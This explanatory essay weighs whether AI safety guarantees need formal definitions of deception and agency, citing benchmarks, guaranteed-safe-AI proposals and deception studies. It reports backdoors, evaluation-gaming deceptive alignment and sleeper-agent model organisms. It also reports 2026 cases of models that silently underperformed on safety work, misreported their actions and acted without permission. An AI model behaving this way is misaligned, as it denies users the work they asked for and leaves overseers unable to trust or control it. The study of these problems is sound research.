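# Do AI safety guarantees require formal definitions of deception and agency?

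## Definitions, specifications and guarantees

A safety guarantee for an AI system is either a proof that the system has a stated property or a sound bound on its probability of failure, given stated assumptions. Engineers can sometimes provide one for a flight controller or a robot, but nobody can yet provide a strong one for the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, states that such guarantees are beyond current models and methods.

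In some of the failures that AI safety researchers fear most, a system deceives the people overseeing it or pursues goals of its own, but "deceive" and "goal" have no agreed mathematical meaning. Some researchers want to define these terms first. They argue that nobody can prove a system never behaves in a certain way without specifying precisely what that behavior is, so the field needs definitional work, meaning research whose main product is a precise definition. Others reply that safety researchers already find and fix real problems with ordinary-language definitions, and that precise ones can wait or may never matter. How much the two groups disagree depends on what counts as a definition and what counts as a guarantee.

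### Deception at three levels of precision

A working definition is one in ordinary language that is good enough to pick out clear cases and open to revision. The evaluation group Apollo Research gave a widely used definition of strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. Its *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) explains the definition mostly through examples. OpenAI's model GPT-4 was strategically deceptive when it lied to a worker on the gig-work site TaskRabbit to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. A pathological liar who tells many people unconnected lies is not strategically deceptive, and neither is a model that flatters users only because its training data contained flattery. Other cases fall on a spectrum between these, since some deceivers plan better and more consistently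 than others. Smith and Chughtai (2025) use the same definition and distinguish strategic deception from error and hallucination.

To score a particular transcript, researchers also need an operational definition, a rule that decides from something observable whether a case counts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides such a rule for lying. The researchers first give a model a prompt that pressures it to misstate a checkable fact, such as a request to draft a press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. A second language model reads all the replies and records which answer, if any, each one gives. A case counts as a lie if the neutral replies agree with each other and the reply under pressure contradicts them. Evasive replies do not count, nor do cases where the neutral replies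 show no consistent belief. Across the ten models from early 2025 in the paper's summary table, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% to 63%.

The scoring rule is narrower than the concept of lying. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something one does not believe with the intent that the listener believe it. They tried to write prompts in which an intent to mislead would be plausible, but the scoring never checks for intent. A model that drafts a false press statement because a user asked for one therefore scores as a liar, whatever its intent. The benchmark also deliberately excludes lies of omission. The automated scoring agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 checked examples, so even with this simple rule, automated and human scorers disagreed about one time in seven.

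A formal definition states a concept in mathematics or logic, so that there is a definite answer to whether it holds in a given model. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a formal definition of deception set in a structural causal game, which is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs together with the probabilities that link them. In the paper's example, a signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. The signaller knows whether it is strong or weak, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that choice and wants to attack weak signallers and leave strong ones alone. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but cares more about not being attacked, so its best policy is to defend every time. The opponent's best reply is to attack only those who retreat.

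Does a weak signaller that defends deceive the opponent about its strength? The definition has three conditions:

- The signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision. It does, because if the opponent were certain not to attack, the signaller would go back to the honest policy of retreating when weak.
- The opponent has a false belief. It does, because it acts just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have acted differently had it seen weakness.
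- The signaller does not share that belief. It does not, because it defends whatever its type, so its behaviour fails the test for believing that it is strong.

The answer is yes, and a short program can find it by checking every possible state of the game. Oddly, though, the last condition, read literally, implies that the signaller does not believe it is weak either, since it would have done the same thing if strong. A formal definition removes doubt about whether a case meets the stated condition, but not about whether the condition matches what people meant by the word.

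The formal definition of deception also depends on a notion of agency, which is why the two concepts are often discussed together in this debate. In Sahbane and colleagues' framework, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and "belief" and "intention" both describe how the agent would adapt.

These three definitions disagree about ordinary cases. A lie that nobody believes is deception under Apollo Research's definition because it is an attempt to deceive, and under the benchmark's because it is a false statement. It is not deception under the formal causal-game definition, because the opponent ends up with no false belief. If a model truthfully lists a fund's good years but leaves out the bad ones so that a customer will buy, this fits Apollo Research's definition and could fit the formal one if it works, but the benchmark would not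 record it. Apollo Research adapted its definition from an earlier one by Ward and colleagues, replacing "intentionally" with "in order to accomplish some outcome" because it considered the two nearly the same in theory and the second much easier to determine in practice.

### What goes into a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a specification, rather than testing it on examples. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a research programme of the same name on three components that such a proof needs when the system acts on the world. The specification states precisely the property the system must satisfy. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces the guarantee by showing, through a proof or a sound bound, that the system meets the specification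 in the world model.

For example, suppose a robot arm must keep the tip of its tool inside a marked zone. The example covers only one edge of that zone, and its numbers are invented.

*Specification.* The tip never crosses the edge.

*World model.* The arm starts at rest inside the zone. A sensor reports the tip's distance from the edge every 10 milliseconds, with an error of at most 0.2 mm. The tip never moves faster than 50 mm per second, so it covers at most 0.5 mm between readings. After an order to stop, it coasts at most 0.2 mm and then stays put.

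*System.* The controller orders a stop whenever a reading is 1 mm or less.

*Verifier.* If the controller lets the arm move, the last reading was above 1 mm, so the tip's true distance from the edge was above 0.8 mm. By the next reading, that distance is still above 0.3 mm. If the controller then orders a stop, the tip coasts to rest more than 0.1 mm from the edge. If the controller lets the arm keep moving, the new reading was also above 1 mm, and the same argument applies again. So the tip never crosses the edge.

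Those few lines cover every path the arm could take, which no number of test runs would. In a real case from surgical robotics, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues proved that a control algorithm that gives a surgeon force feedback was in general unsafe, and described exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a replacement and produced a machine-checked proof that it is safe for all possible inputs. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, 2013) walks through a simplified version, with a proof that the controller keeps the tool on the right side of a single boundary.

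The proof that the invented arm is "safe for all possible inputs" assumes that the tip coasts 0.2 mm. If the brake wears out and the tip starts to coast 1 mm, it can cross the edge, even though every line of the proof remains correct. A guarantee always depends on its assumptions in this way. *The Singapore Consensus* includes this condition when it describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Earlier work on formal methods makes the same point. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) says that designers make their assumptions explicit in the description of a system's environment, and *Sciduction* (2012) warns that verification can miss bugs when that description is wrong.

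A guarantee can sometimes account for uncertainty about its assumptions. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification relative to that model for n steps. The system will then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the arm, which takes 100 readings per second, a one-in-a-million chance of error at each reading gives a bound of about 70% after an hour and below 0.1% after a day. The arm may do far better than that, but the proof gives no reason to expect it, so this kind of guarantee is useful for long-running systems only if their world models are very good.

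A specification that forbids a system from deceiving its users needs a formal account of false belief and of what it means to aim at causing one. The world model also has to represent users' beliefs and how text changes them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the similar case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and find problems with two ways of specifying it. Defining harm by its results requires a very detailed world model. Requiring only that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is hard to do with a black box. They expect similar problems with a rule against lying. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already listed environment modelling and formal specification among the five main challenges for verifying systems that use machine learning.

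### Building the right system

Even with a flawless proof and an accurate world model, a system can cause harm if its specification is wrong. Suppose somebody drew the arm's zone from last week's scan and the patient's anatomy has shifted since. The tip can stay inside the zone and still cut the wrong tissue. *The Singapore Consensus* applies the standard engineering distinction between verification, which shows that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"), and validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society ("did I build the right system?"). *Sciduction* raises the same concern about verification, noting that deciding when it is finished often depends on whether engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones.

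Validation for the arm means looking at the scan, but for deception it is most of the difficulty. Suppose a developer proved that a model never lies by the benchmark's scoring rule. The proof would cover only contradictions between two sets of replies, so the model could still mislead people by omission. No further proof could show that the rule captures deception, because that is a question about what people mean and want. Formal definitions do help with validation in one way, because outsiders can inspect a written specification and object to it.

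"Safety" has the same problem. In February 2025, a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania brought together researchers from a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems and from neighbouring fields. One of its four working groups had the job of defining the word. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), concludes that "there does not exist one concise definition". Participants' examples of safety included a quadrotor not hitting the ceiling, the "absence of outliers" and "bad things do not happen". They agreed that safety depends on context, because a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. The report also notes that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties, which concern meaning, because they typically have no analytical form. Deception is a semantic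 property, unlike the quadrotor's avoidance of the ceiling.

### Three claims inside one question

People who say that AI safety needs formal definitions may be making any of three claims, and they often run them together:

- **(a)** A proof needs a formally stated property.
- **(b)** For advanced AI, that property must involve deception, agency or harm.
- **(c)** Adequate safety requires proof.

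Few people would dispute claim (a). It is close to true by definition, since a verifier needs a specification to check against, but the meaning of "guarantee" is somewhat loose. Dalrymple and colleagues allow an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm where nobody can formally define the behaviour in question. They also allow specifications in which a neural network represents a concept that is hard to write down.

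The arm example counts against claim (b), because the specification doesn't refer to the arm's goals and the proof still works. Dalrymple and colleagues list other properties of this sort, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also note that a safety property can be easier to formalise for a whole system than for its parts, and that a conservative property can be sufficient for safety without being necessary. However, they think general-purpose assistants may need specifications that invoke broad definitions of harm. Whether (b) is true depends on whether limits on what a system can do are enough when the system is capable and may be working against its overseers. If (b) is true, the guarantees are out of reach unless deception and agency can be defined precisely enough to verify, which is a separate dispute.

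Claim (c) concerns testing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, and point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. The alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence can include proof, but also red-teaming, monitoring and experiments on models built to misbehave. Much of it comes from studies that use working or operational definitions, so the debate over whether loosely defined findings can be trusted is relevant to (c), as is the track record of safety work done without formal definitions.

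Whether safety *guarantees* require formal definitions of deception and agency depends, read literally, only on (a) and (b). Claim (c) determines how much the answer matters. Someone who accepts (b) but rejects (c) can agree that a guarantee against deception needs a formal definition of it, and still see no reason to wait for one. If they instead accept (c) and reject (b), they will want proofs, but about properties more like the edge of the arm's zone.

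## The case that safety guarantees need formal definitions

Dalrymple and colleagues give the fullest version of this view. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have to show that what they build is safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same rule for AI systems above some threshold of risk. They think testing cannot meet that standard for advanced AI, but a proof or a sound bound could. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that proof is probably the only way to control AI that outsmarts people. Both later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper with Dalrymple. Neither paper is mainly an attempt to define deception. The argument starts from what tests miss and concludes that proof is needed, and a proof requires definitions.

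### What tests leave open

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of getting through a million miles without failing. The tester needs about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million, and about three billion to be equally confident that it is below one per billion. These estimates also assume that driving conditions stay the same, but human drivers could start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

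More testing eventually reduces that kind of doubt, but it does much less against a system that behaves differently under test. Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system uses features unique to the test environment to subvert the evaluation. A million clean tests of such a system give almost no information about how it will act in use, because it behaves well on exactly the inputs that are tested.

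The possibility of deception is therefore a reason to want proofs, even of properties that have nothing to do with deception. A proof that a machine can't make a certain pathogen covers every input, so it holds whether or not the software can tell when it is being tested. But this argument doesn't by itself give a reason to define deception.

The argument for formal definitions comes from Goodhart's law, the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Developers can rarely measure harm or honesty directly, so they measure something that usually goes along with it, and the two can diverge once a system optimises for the measure. The MASK benchmark, for example, does not count evasive replies as lies, so a model trained to score well on it could learn to dodge every awkward question and get an excellent score. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude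 that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for a system that plans or optimises strongly. The text alone is enough for a verifier to check "never print this sentence", but not to check a rule about what users come to believe.

Goodhart's law applies to formal definitions too. If a formula for deception misses some way of misleading people, a strong optimiser can find that gap, as it could in a benchmark, and the proof will still be valid. So this step of the argument supports *accurate* specifications, and a formal one can be inaccurate. But a formal specification lets people look for gaps before any system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help, for example by producing cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. They also require that a system can satisfy the specification completely, unlike a reward that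 can always go higher, which reduces the incentive to keep optimising for it. That seems less helpful if the system is maximising something else, such as sales, and the specification limits how much it can achieve.

One argument for formal definitions rests on an analogy between AI and bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a decent argument for better world models but a weaker one for formal definitions, since engineers could always tell whether a bridge had collapsed without formally defining collapse.

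### Proof as a barrier

Tegmark and Omohundro designed their proposal to withstand a superintelligent opponent, or a person with a superintelligent tool. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) argued that guardrails are only attempts to prevent harm, and that "trying is not enough" against such an opponent.

Proof is attractive here because nobody has to trust whoever produced it. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small trusted checker would accept or reject the pair. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only software with such a proof, called proof-carrying code. They expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural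 networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code.

Under this plan, AI systems discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. People write the specification, and AI helps them check that nothing is missing. There is some evidence that AI can do the coding and proving. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates for AI-written verified code of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He also reported that success at automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Success here means meeting a given specification, so these figures don't show that anybody can write one for honesty. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, writing the specification will make up a larger share of the remaining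 difficulty.

Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees about deception. They write that an organisation that wants to be sure its AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. Their argument shows why a definition of lying would be valuable, but they do not explain how to write "never lies" as a formula. They recommend starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials, before worrying about "don't drive humanity extinct".

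### How much has to be formal

Some critics suspect that an adequate specification would be about as hard to write as a full mathematical account of human values. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked, and such an account is only the highest level. The invented examples on the right apply each level to a rule against deceiving users.

| Level | Type of specification | Invented example |
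|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No rule |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions and preferences | Raters flag answers that feel misleading |
| 2 | Natural language, as a black-box AI interprets it | "Do not deceive users", with a language model as judge |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties | The system never edits the log that its overseers read |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components for human concepts | "The user is never misled", with a trained network deciding what counts as misled |
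| 5 | AI-written formal parts, all audited by people | A definition of deception that AI assembles from parts people have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of deception that people write themselves |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | A rule that also gets fiction and surprise parties right |

The paper's discussion sets no minimum level of specification for guaranteed safe AI. It sorts whole research programmes into those that belong to the family, those that may belong or nearly do, and those that don't. But its formal definition of a specification is permissive, covering any function that gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1. This definition doesn't require a person to have written out the concept.

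At Level 4, developers might train a network on human judgements about whether a person has been misled, then use it inside a logical rule that the user is never misled. A proof would show that the system never reaches a state that the network labels as misleading. This gives developers a specification to verify against without a written definition of deception. But if the network wrongly passes one kind of half-truth, a system under pressure to persuade may settle on that kind, as Goodhart's law predicts. Level 4 therefore gives up some of the accuracy that the argument for guarantees requires.

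At level 6 people would have to write the definition themselves, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a possible definition of harm. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a chatbot tells a sick user not to see a doctor, and outcomes have values from 0 to 1. The user ends up at 0.3, the default is 0.8, and advice to see a doctor would have led to 0.9, so the chatbot caused harm. If the default were 0.2, the same advice would not count as harm, because 0.3 is above the default. The definition gives a definite answer in both cases, but somebody has to choose the default, and much of the disagreement about harm is likely to become disagreement about that choice. The paper calls the definition a starting point and says that implementing it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it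 mildly".

Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. The lower levels are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials at level 1 through standardised and randomised tests to automated searches for failures. At level 5, these searches also examine the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the input space the search has covered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, such as a proof that the probability is zero, and level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues state that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10.

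Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than that, since it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. For behaviour nobody can formally define, they accept estimated bounds on harm that only have to converge with more computation. This matters a great deal for deception, because a developer without a definition of it could still qualify by estimating the chance that the system harms somebody. But an estimate that eventually converges can still be wrong when the system is released, so it is not a guarantee in the strict sense of a proof or a sound bound. The estimate also requires a way to decide which outcomes count as harm, presumably a learned judge like the one at level 4.

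So the programme doesn't require a mathematical theory of human values, or even a written definition of deception. It avoids these requirements partly by accepting weaker assurances for the concepts that are hardest to define. Anyone who wants a level 9 bound on deception itself, without relying on a network's labels, still needs a written definition.

### How errors in the world model add up

The specification is not the only part that has to be accurate. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote, weakens quickly even when the world model is good. If the model's chance of error ε is at most 0.001 per step, the guarantee is:

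- over 100 steps, 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90;
- over 1,000 steps, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

If each step has an independent one in 1,000 chance of error, the probability of no errors falls below one half after 693 steps. Keeping that probability at 0.99 over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. If a step is one chatbot message, a busy service completes 1,000 steps almost at once. For a rule against deception, each step includes a prediction about what a person will come to believe.

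The calculation also tacitly assumes that the chance of an error is at most ε at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could occur in different runs, and the guaranteed minimum chance of an error-free run over n steps is 1 − nε. That is still 0.90 after 100 steps, but it falls to zero after 1,000.

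As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues propose running the system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. Time limits alone do not improve the overall guarantee, because ten periods of 100 steps, each with a guarantee of about 0.90, still combine to the same 0.37. They help if each new check uses fresh observations to make the model more accurate, or if monitors detect that the model is failing and switch to a safe backup in time.

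People are the hardest thing to model. The paper suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the property for all of them, rather than predicting exactly what a person will do. This works well when the set is wide enough to cover what people actually do and small enough to be useful. For deception, the set could easily fail both conditions. If it includes users who might misread anything, almost every message could mislead somebody, and only a silent system would pass.

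Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such worries that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure a property, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. That seems right about ensuring a property, but a developer can test a system with real users without predicting how they will react, so the lack of a good model is a bigger problem for proofs than for tests. Tests still have all the gaps described above, which is partly why Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes both proofs and tests.

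### Does every safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro use Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is necessary. By that theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A "model" here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold, not an AI model or a world model. They argue that because computers have only finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do so.

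The argument fails without the assumption of finite states, because "this program never opens the valve" is a claim about the ordinary sequence of steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. The standard axioms of arithmetic also hold in other structures, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A statement can be true of every ordinary step but false in one of these structures, and then it can't be proved from those axioms.

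For example, a program with unlimited memory could go through every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic, one at a time, and open the valve if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever. But proving from the same axioms that it stays shut would amount to proving that they are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the program is safe and has no flaw for an adversary to find, even though those axioms do not prove it safe. Stronger axioms can prove this program safe, but the same construction then produces another safe program that they cannot prove safe.

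Tegmark and Omohundro are right in principle about real computers, which have a fixed amount of memory. One could list every state that the machine can reach under every possible input and check whether any of them is bad. If none is, the list is a proof, and if one is, the path to it shows how to violate the property. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, which is far too many to list. A short proof may exist when the program has a structure that people can reason about, as the controller of a robot arm does, but the completeness theorem doesn't limit how long a proof can be, so it gives no reason to expect a usable one for a large neural network.

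A better argument applies to systems designed to be verified. Engineers need only one program that does the job and has a short safety proof. They can discard the rest, including safe programs that nobody can prove safe. Proof-carrying code takes this approach, which doesn't rely on Gödel's results. The approach's success depends on whether verifiable programs can match neural networks at useful tasks, which Tegmark and Omohundro expect but have not shown.

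Gödel's completeness theorem applies to statements in a formal language, and "this system never deceives anyone" is not one until someone formally defines deception. A computer's finite memory doesn't remove the need for a definition, because whether a message misleads depends on the reader, who is not part of the computer's state. The theorem can support claim (a), that a proof needs a formally stated property, but it cannot show that a good formal statement of deception exists or help us find one.

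### When the agent's own beliefs are wrong

Researchers who favour formal methods have also raised an objection. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) present their definition of safe AI as a refinement of the one by Dalrymple and colleagues, under which a policy is verified relative to a given model. They are concerned about an agent that acts rationally on mistaken beliefs about the world. Such an agent might go on deceiving even where deception doesn't benefit it, so a guarantee that assumes accurate beliefs could fail.

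In their game, an agent repeatedly chooses between honesty, which always earns 10 points, and deception, which earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent gets caught. Deception earns more than honesty on average only if the chance of getting caught is below (100 − 10) / (100 + 100), or 45%. The agent learns from experience, but it can only hold beliefs within a fixed range. Suppose the true chance is 60%, so that deception loses 20 points on average, but the agent cannot believe the chance is above 10%. After many failures it settles on 10%, the closest it can get to the truth. It then expects deception to earn 80 points on average, so it keeps deceiving.

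Xu and colleagues prove that whenever honesty is really the better choice, the long-run result depends only on where the agent's range of beliefs lies relative to the 45% threshold. The agent always ends up deceiving if the whole range is below the threshold, and always ends up honest if the whole range is above it. If the range includes the threshold, honesty can be stable but deception remains possible, because an agent that never deceives never learns how likely it is to get caught.

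They then ran the game on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, using system prompts to set their beliefs. Models with the overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even as the chance of getting caught approached 100%, while models with the pessimistic prompt almost never deceived, even when that chance was zero. Models with the mixed prompt fell in between. These results fit the theory, but the prompts imposed the beliefs that were supposed to explain the behaviour, so the experiment may partly measure how closely models follow their prompts.

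The result counts against only some kinds of proof in guaranteed safe AI. The agent holds the mistaken beliefs, while the verifier uses a separate world model. A proof that the agent never takes the deceptive action, whatever it has observed, holds even if all the agent's beliefs are false. The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also treats a policy as a rule for acting on the entire history of observations, so a proof about the policy covers whatever the agent learns from that history. The objection applies when a proof relies on incentives, for example by assuming that the agent will be honest because detection is likely, or when engineers verify a snapshot of a system and then let it keep learning. In those cases, the world model must represent the agent's beliefs correctly.

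Xu and colleagues call a system safe if it cannot settle into any behaviour on a list of unsafe actions. Their definition is precise, but it takes the list as given. In their game, the "deceptive" action is a gamble with a large prize and a large penalty. No other player has beliefs, so nobody ends up with a false one, and the theorem would be equally true if the action were called something else. To apply the theorem to a real chatbot, somebody would first have to decide which of its messages are deceptive.

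## The case that safety work can proceed with working definitions

People who accept loose definitions agree that somebody has to decide which messages are deceptive. They think researchers can usually decide well enough to find a problem and work on it, and that waiting for a formal definition would do more harm than good. Some also doubt that formal methods will handle deception soon.

### Choosing a definition for its use

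Apollo Research drew its definition of strategic deception from Ward and colleagues and from *AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023). The survey defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Apollo Research dropped "other than the truth" because it found the phrase confusing. It also counted failed attempts as deception, which suits an organisation that wants to catch deceptive models early.

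It then defined an AI as deceptively aligned if it has goals its designers did not intend and uses strategic deception to achieve them. Suppose a company secretly instructs its model to lie to users for profit, and the model obeys. The model is strategically deceptive but not deceptively aligned, because it does what its designers wanted. The distinction is useful in practice because that model needs different instructions, not a new way of training.

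Aidan O'Gara, who wrote *Hoodwinked* (2023) and co-wrote the survey by Park and colleagues, replied under the post. He asked about a model whose training rewards it for echoing users' opinions, so it learns to infer and repeat what each user believes. This seems to count as deceptive alignment under Apollo Research's definitions. But the model need not know that it is in training or behave differently when nobody is watching, and its developers could fix it by changing the reward. He also pointed to deception that nobody plans, which "strategic" deception excludes. One example is a robot hand that learned to fool the people rating it.

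He had spent more than 100 hours thinking and writing about these categories for the survey and for his own paper. The survey omits a taxonomy because its authors had none they could defend. He added that the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* takes 17,000 words to explain that philosophers disagree about what lying and deception are. He still thought it important to tell the public about the problem in broad terms, while admitting that the definitions are messy.

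A supporter of definitional work could object that a hundred hours is only about two and a half working weeks, so O'Gara's failure to find a clean taxonomy is weak evidence of what a proper research effort would find. But the survey collected examples of AI systems misleading people, and recommended rules for such systems, without the taxonomy.

A co-author of Apollo Research's post replied that a definition covering every dangerous kind of deception wouldn't be very useful, and that it would be better to keep terms like "strategic deception" for narrower classes that "meaningfully narrow the solution space for detection and prevention". By this standard, a definition is good if the cases it groups together can be detected and prevented in similar ways. Researchers find that out by trying, so they would expect to revise the definition as they go. A definition fixed in advance could easily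 group the wrong cases together, even if it was precise.

### What studies have found

For his experiments, O'Gara defined deception as behaviour that systematically causes others to adopt false beliefs. In the game, language models play characters locked in a house. Most search for a key to escape, while one is assigned to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors talk, then vote on whom to banish. O'Gara used four OpenAI models, from a small version of GPT-3 to GPT-4, and ran 50 or 100 games for each pairing.

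The eyewitness results are the most informative, because a player who saw the murder already knows who did it, so discussion can only mislead them. When GPT-3 Curie played the innocent characters, eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time with it. Players who had seen nothing did better after discussion, and overall, groups banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without it. When GPT-3.5 played, eyewitnesses always voted correctly, with or without discussion.

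O'Gara didn't need a theory of belief or intention to study deception. The study treated votes as a proxy for beliefs and compared games with and without discussion to measure its effect. The evidence has weaknesses. Some eyewitnesses may have voted wrongly after discussion because they followed an innocent player's mistaken accusation, or because a weak model votes less accurately after a longer prompt. More advanced models were harder to catch in 18 of 24 comparisons, but GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures. Because the game assigns one player the role of killer, it tests models' ability to deceive, not their inclination to do so. A formal definition might have drawn attention to some of these problems, but fixing them requires better controls.

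Research of this kind has since grown into a field. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), covers detection methods that use a model's behaviour or its internals, and benchmarks in static and interactive settings. It adopts a formal definition based on signalling theory from the study of animal deception, but researchers did not need one before doing the studies it reviews.

Researchers can also avoid part of the definitional problem by building the flaw themselves. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes this approach in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give a suspected flaw so that they can study it. For the paper "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and his colleagues built models to represent two threats, deceptive alignment and deliberate poisoning of a model, and then tested techniques that developers might use against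 them. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", they instead studied the circumstances in which bad behaviour emerges. Researchers who plant a flaw know what to look for after applying a remedy. They only need to define it well enough to recognise it again, although a planted flaw may differ from one that arises by itself.

In a more recent case, developers traced a failure without settling what to call it. According to a second-hand report by Inc. Russia, OpenAI received complaints in late August 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra was quietly underperforming on AI safety research. OpenAI then ran targeted tests, in which the model met 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety scenarios, compared with 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities. That gap alone could mean the safety tasks were harder. Eight specific examples are stronger evidence. In one, the model would not fix errors in a training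 pipeline. In another, which involved a safety evaluation, it left out a source that described violence. When the model judged a request unsafe, it silently stopped working instead of openly refusing.

OpenAI's engineers thought that safety training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and they found a grading tool that gave hidden refusals higher scores than open ones. They found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging research to deceive users or hide its abilities. The behaviour was therefore probably not strategic deception in Apollo Research's sense, though it was deception in O'Gara's if it regularly left researchers believing that the work was complete. The engineers could identify the grader that needed correcting without choosing between these definitions.

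In the exchange with O'Gara, an Apollo Research author tentatively guessed that unintended deception would matter less as models became more capable, because a capable model would notice what it was doing and then either stop or continue on purpose. The GPT-6 Astra case also counts a little against this guess, since the model is far more capable than any from 2023 and apparently still misled people without planning to.

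### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, loosely defined concepts helped decide whether a major product would be released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the fullest account, reports an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to external tools even when that might be unsafe.

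Testers can work with everyday definitions of deception and agency. They can check for deception by comparing a model's report with a log of what it did, and for agency by comparing its actions with what the user allowed. They can make both comparisons without deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone or had goals of its own.

A definition that is too rough to show that a model is safe can also be good enough to compare the model with its predecessor. Suppose a scoring rule catches only half of all misleading reports, but does so equally well for both models. If the old model misleads users in 20 of 1,000 tasks and the new one in 60, the tester will count 10 and 30 and correctly conclude that the rate has tripled. The comparison will be wrong if the new model misleads in ways that the rule is more likely to miss. A tester also could not use this rule to show that a model *never*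 misleads users.

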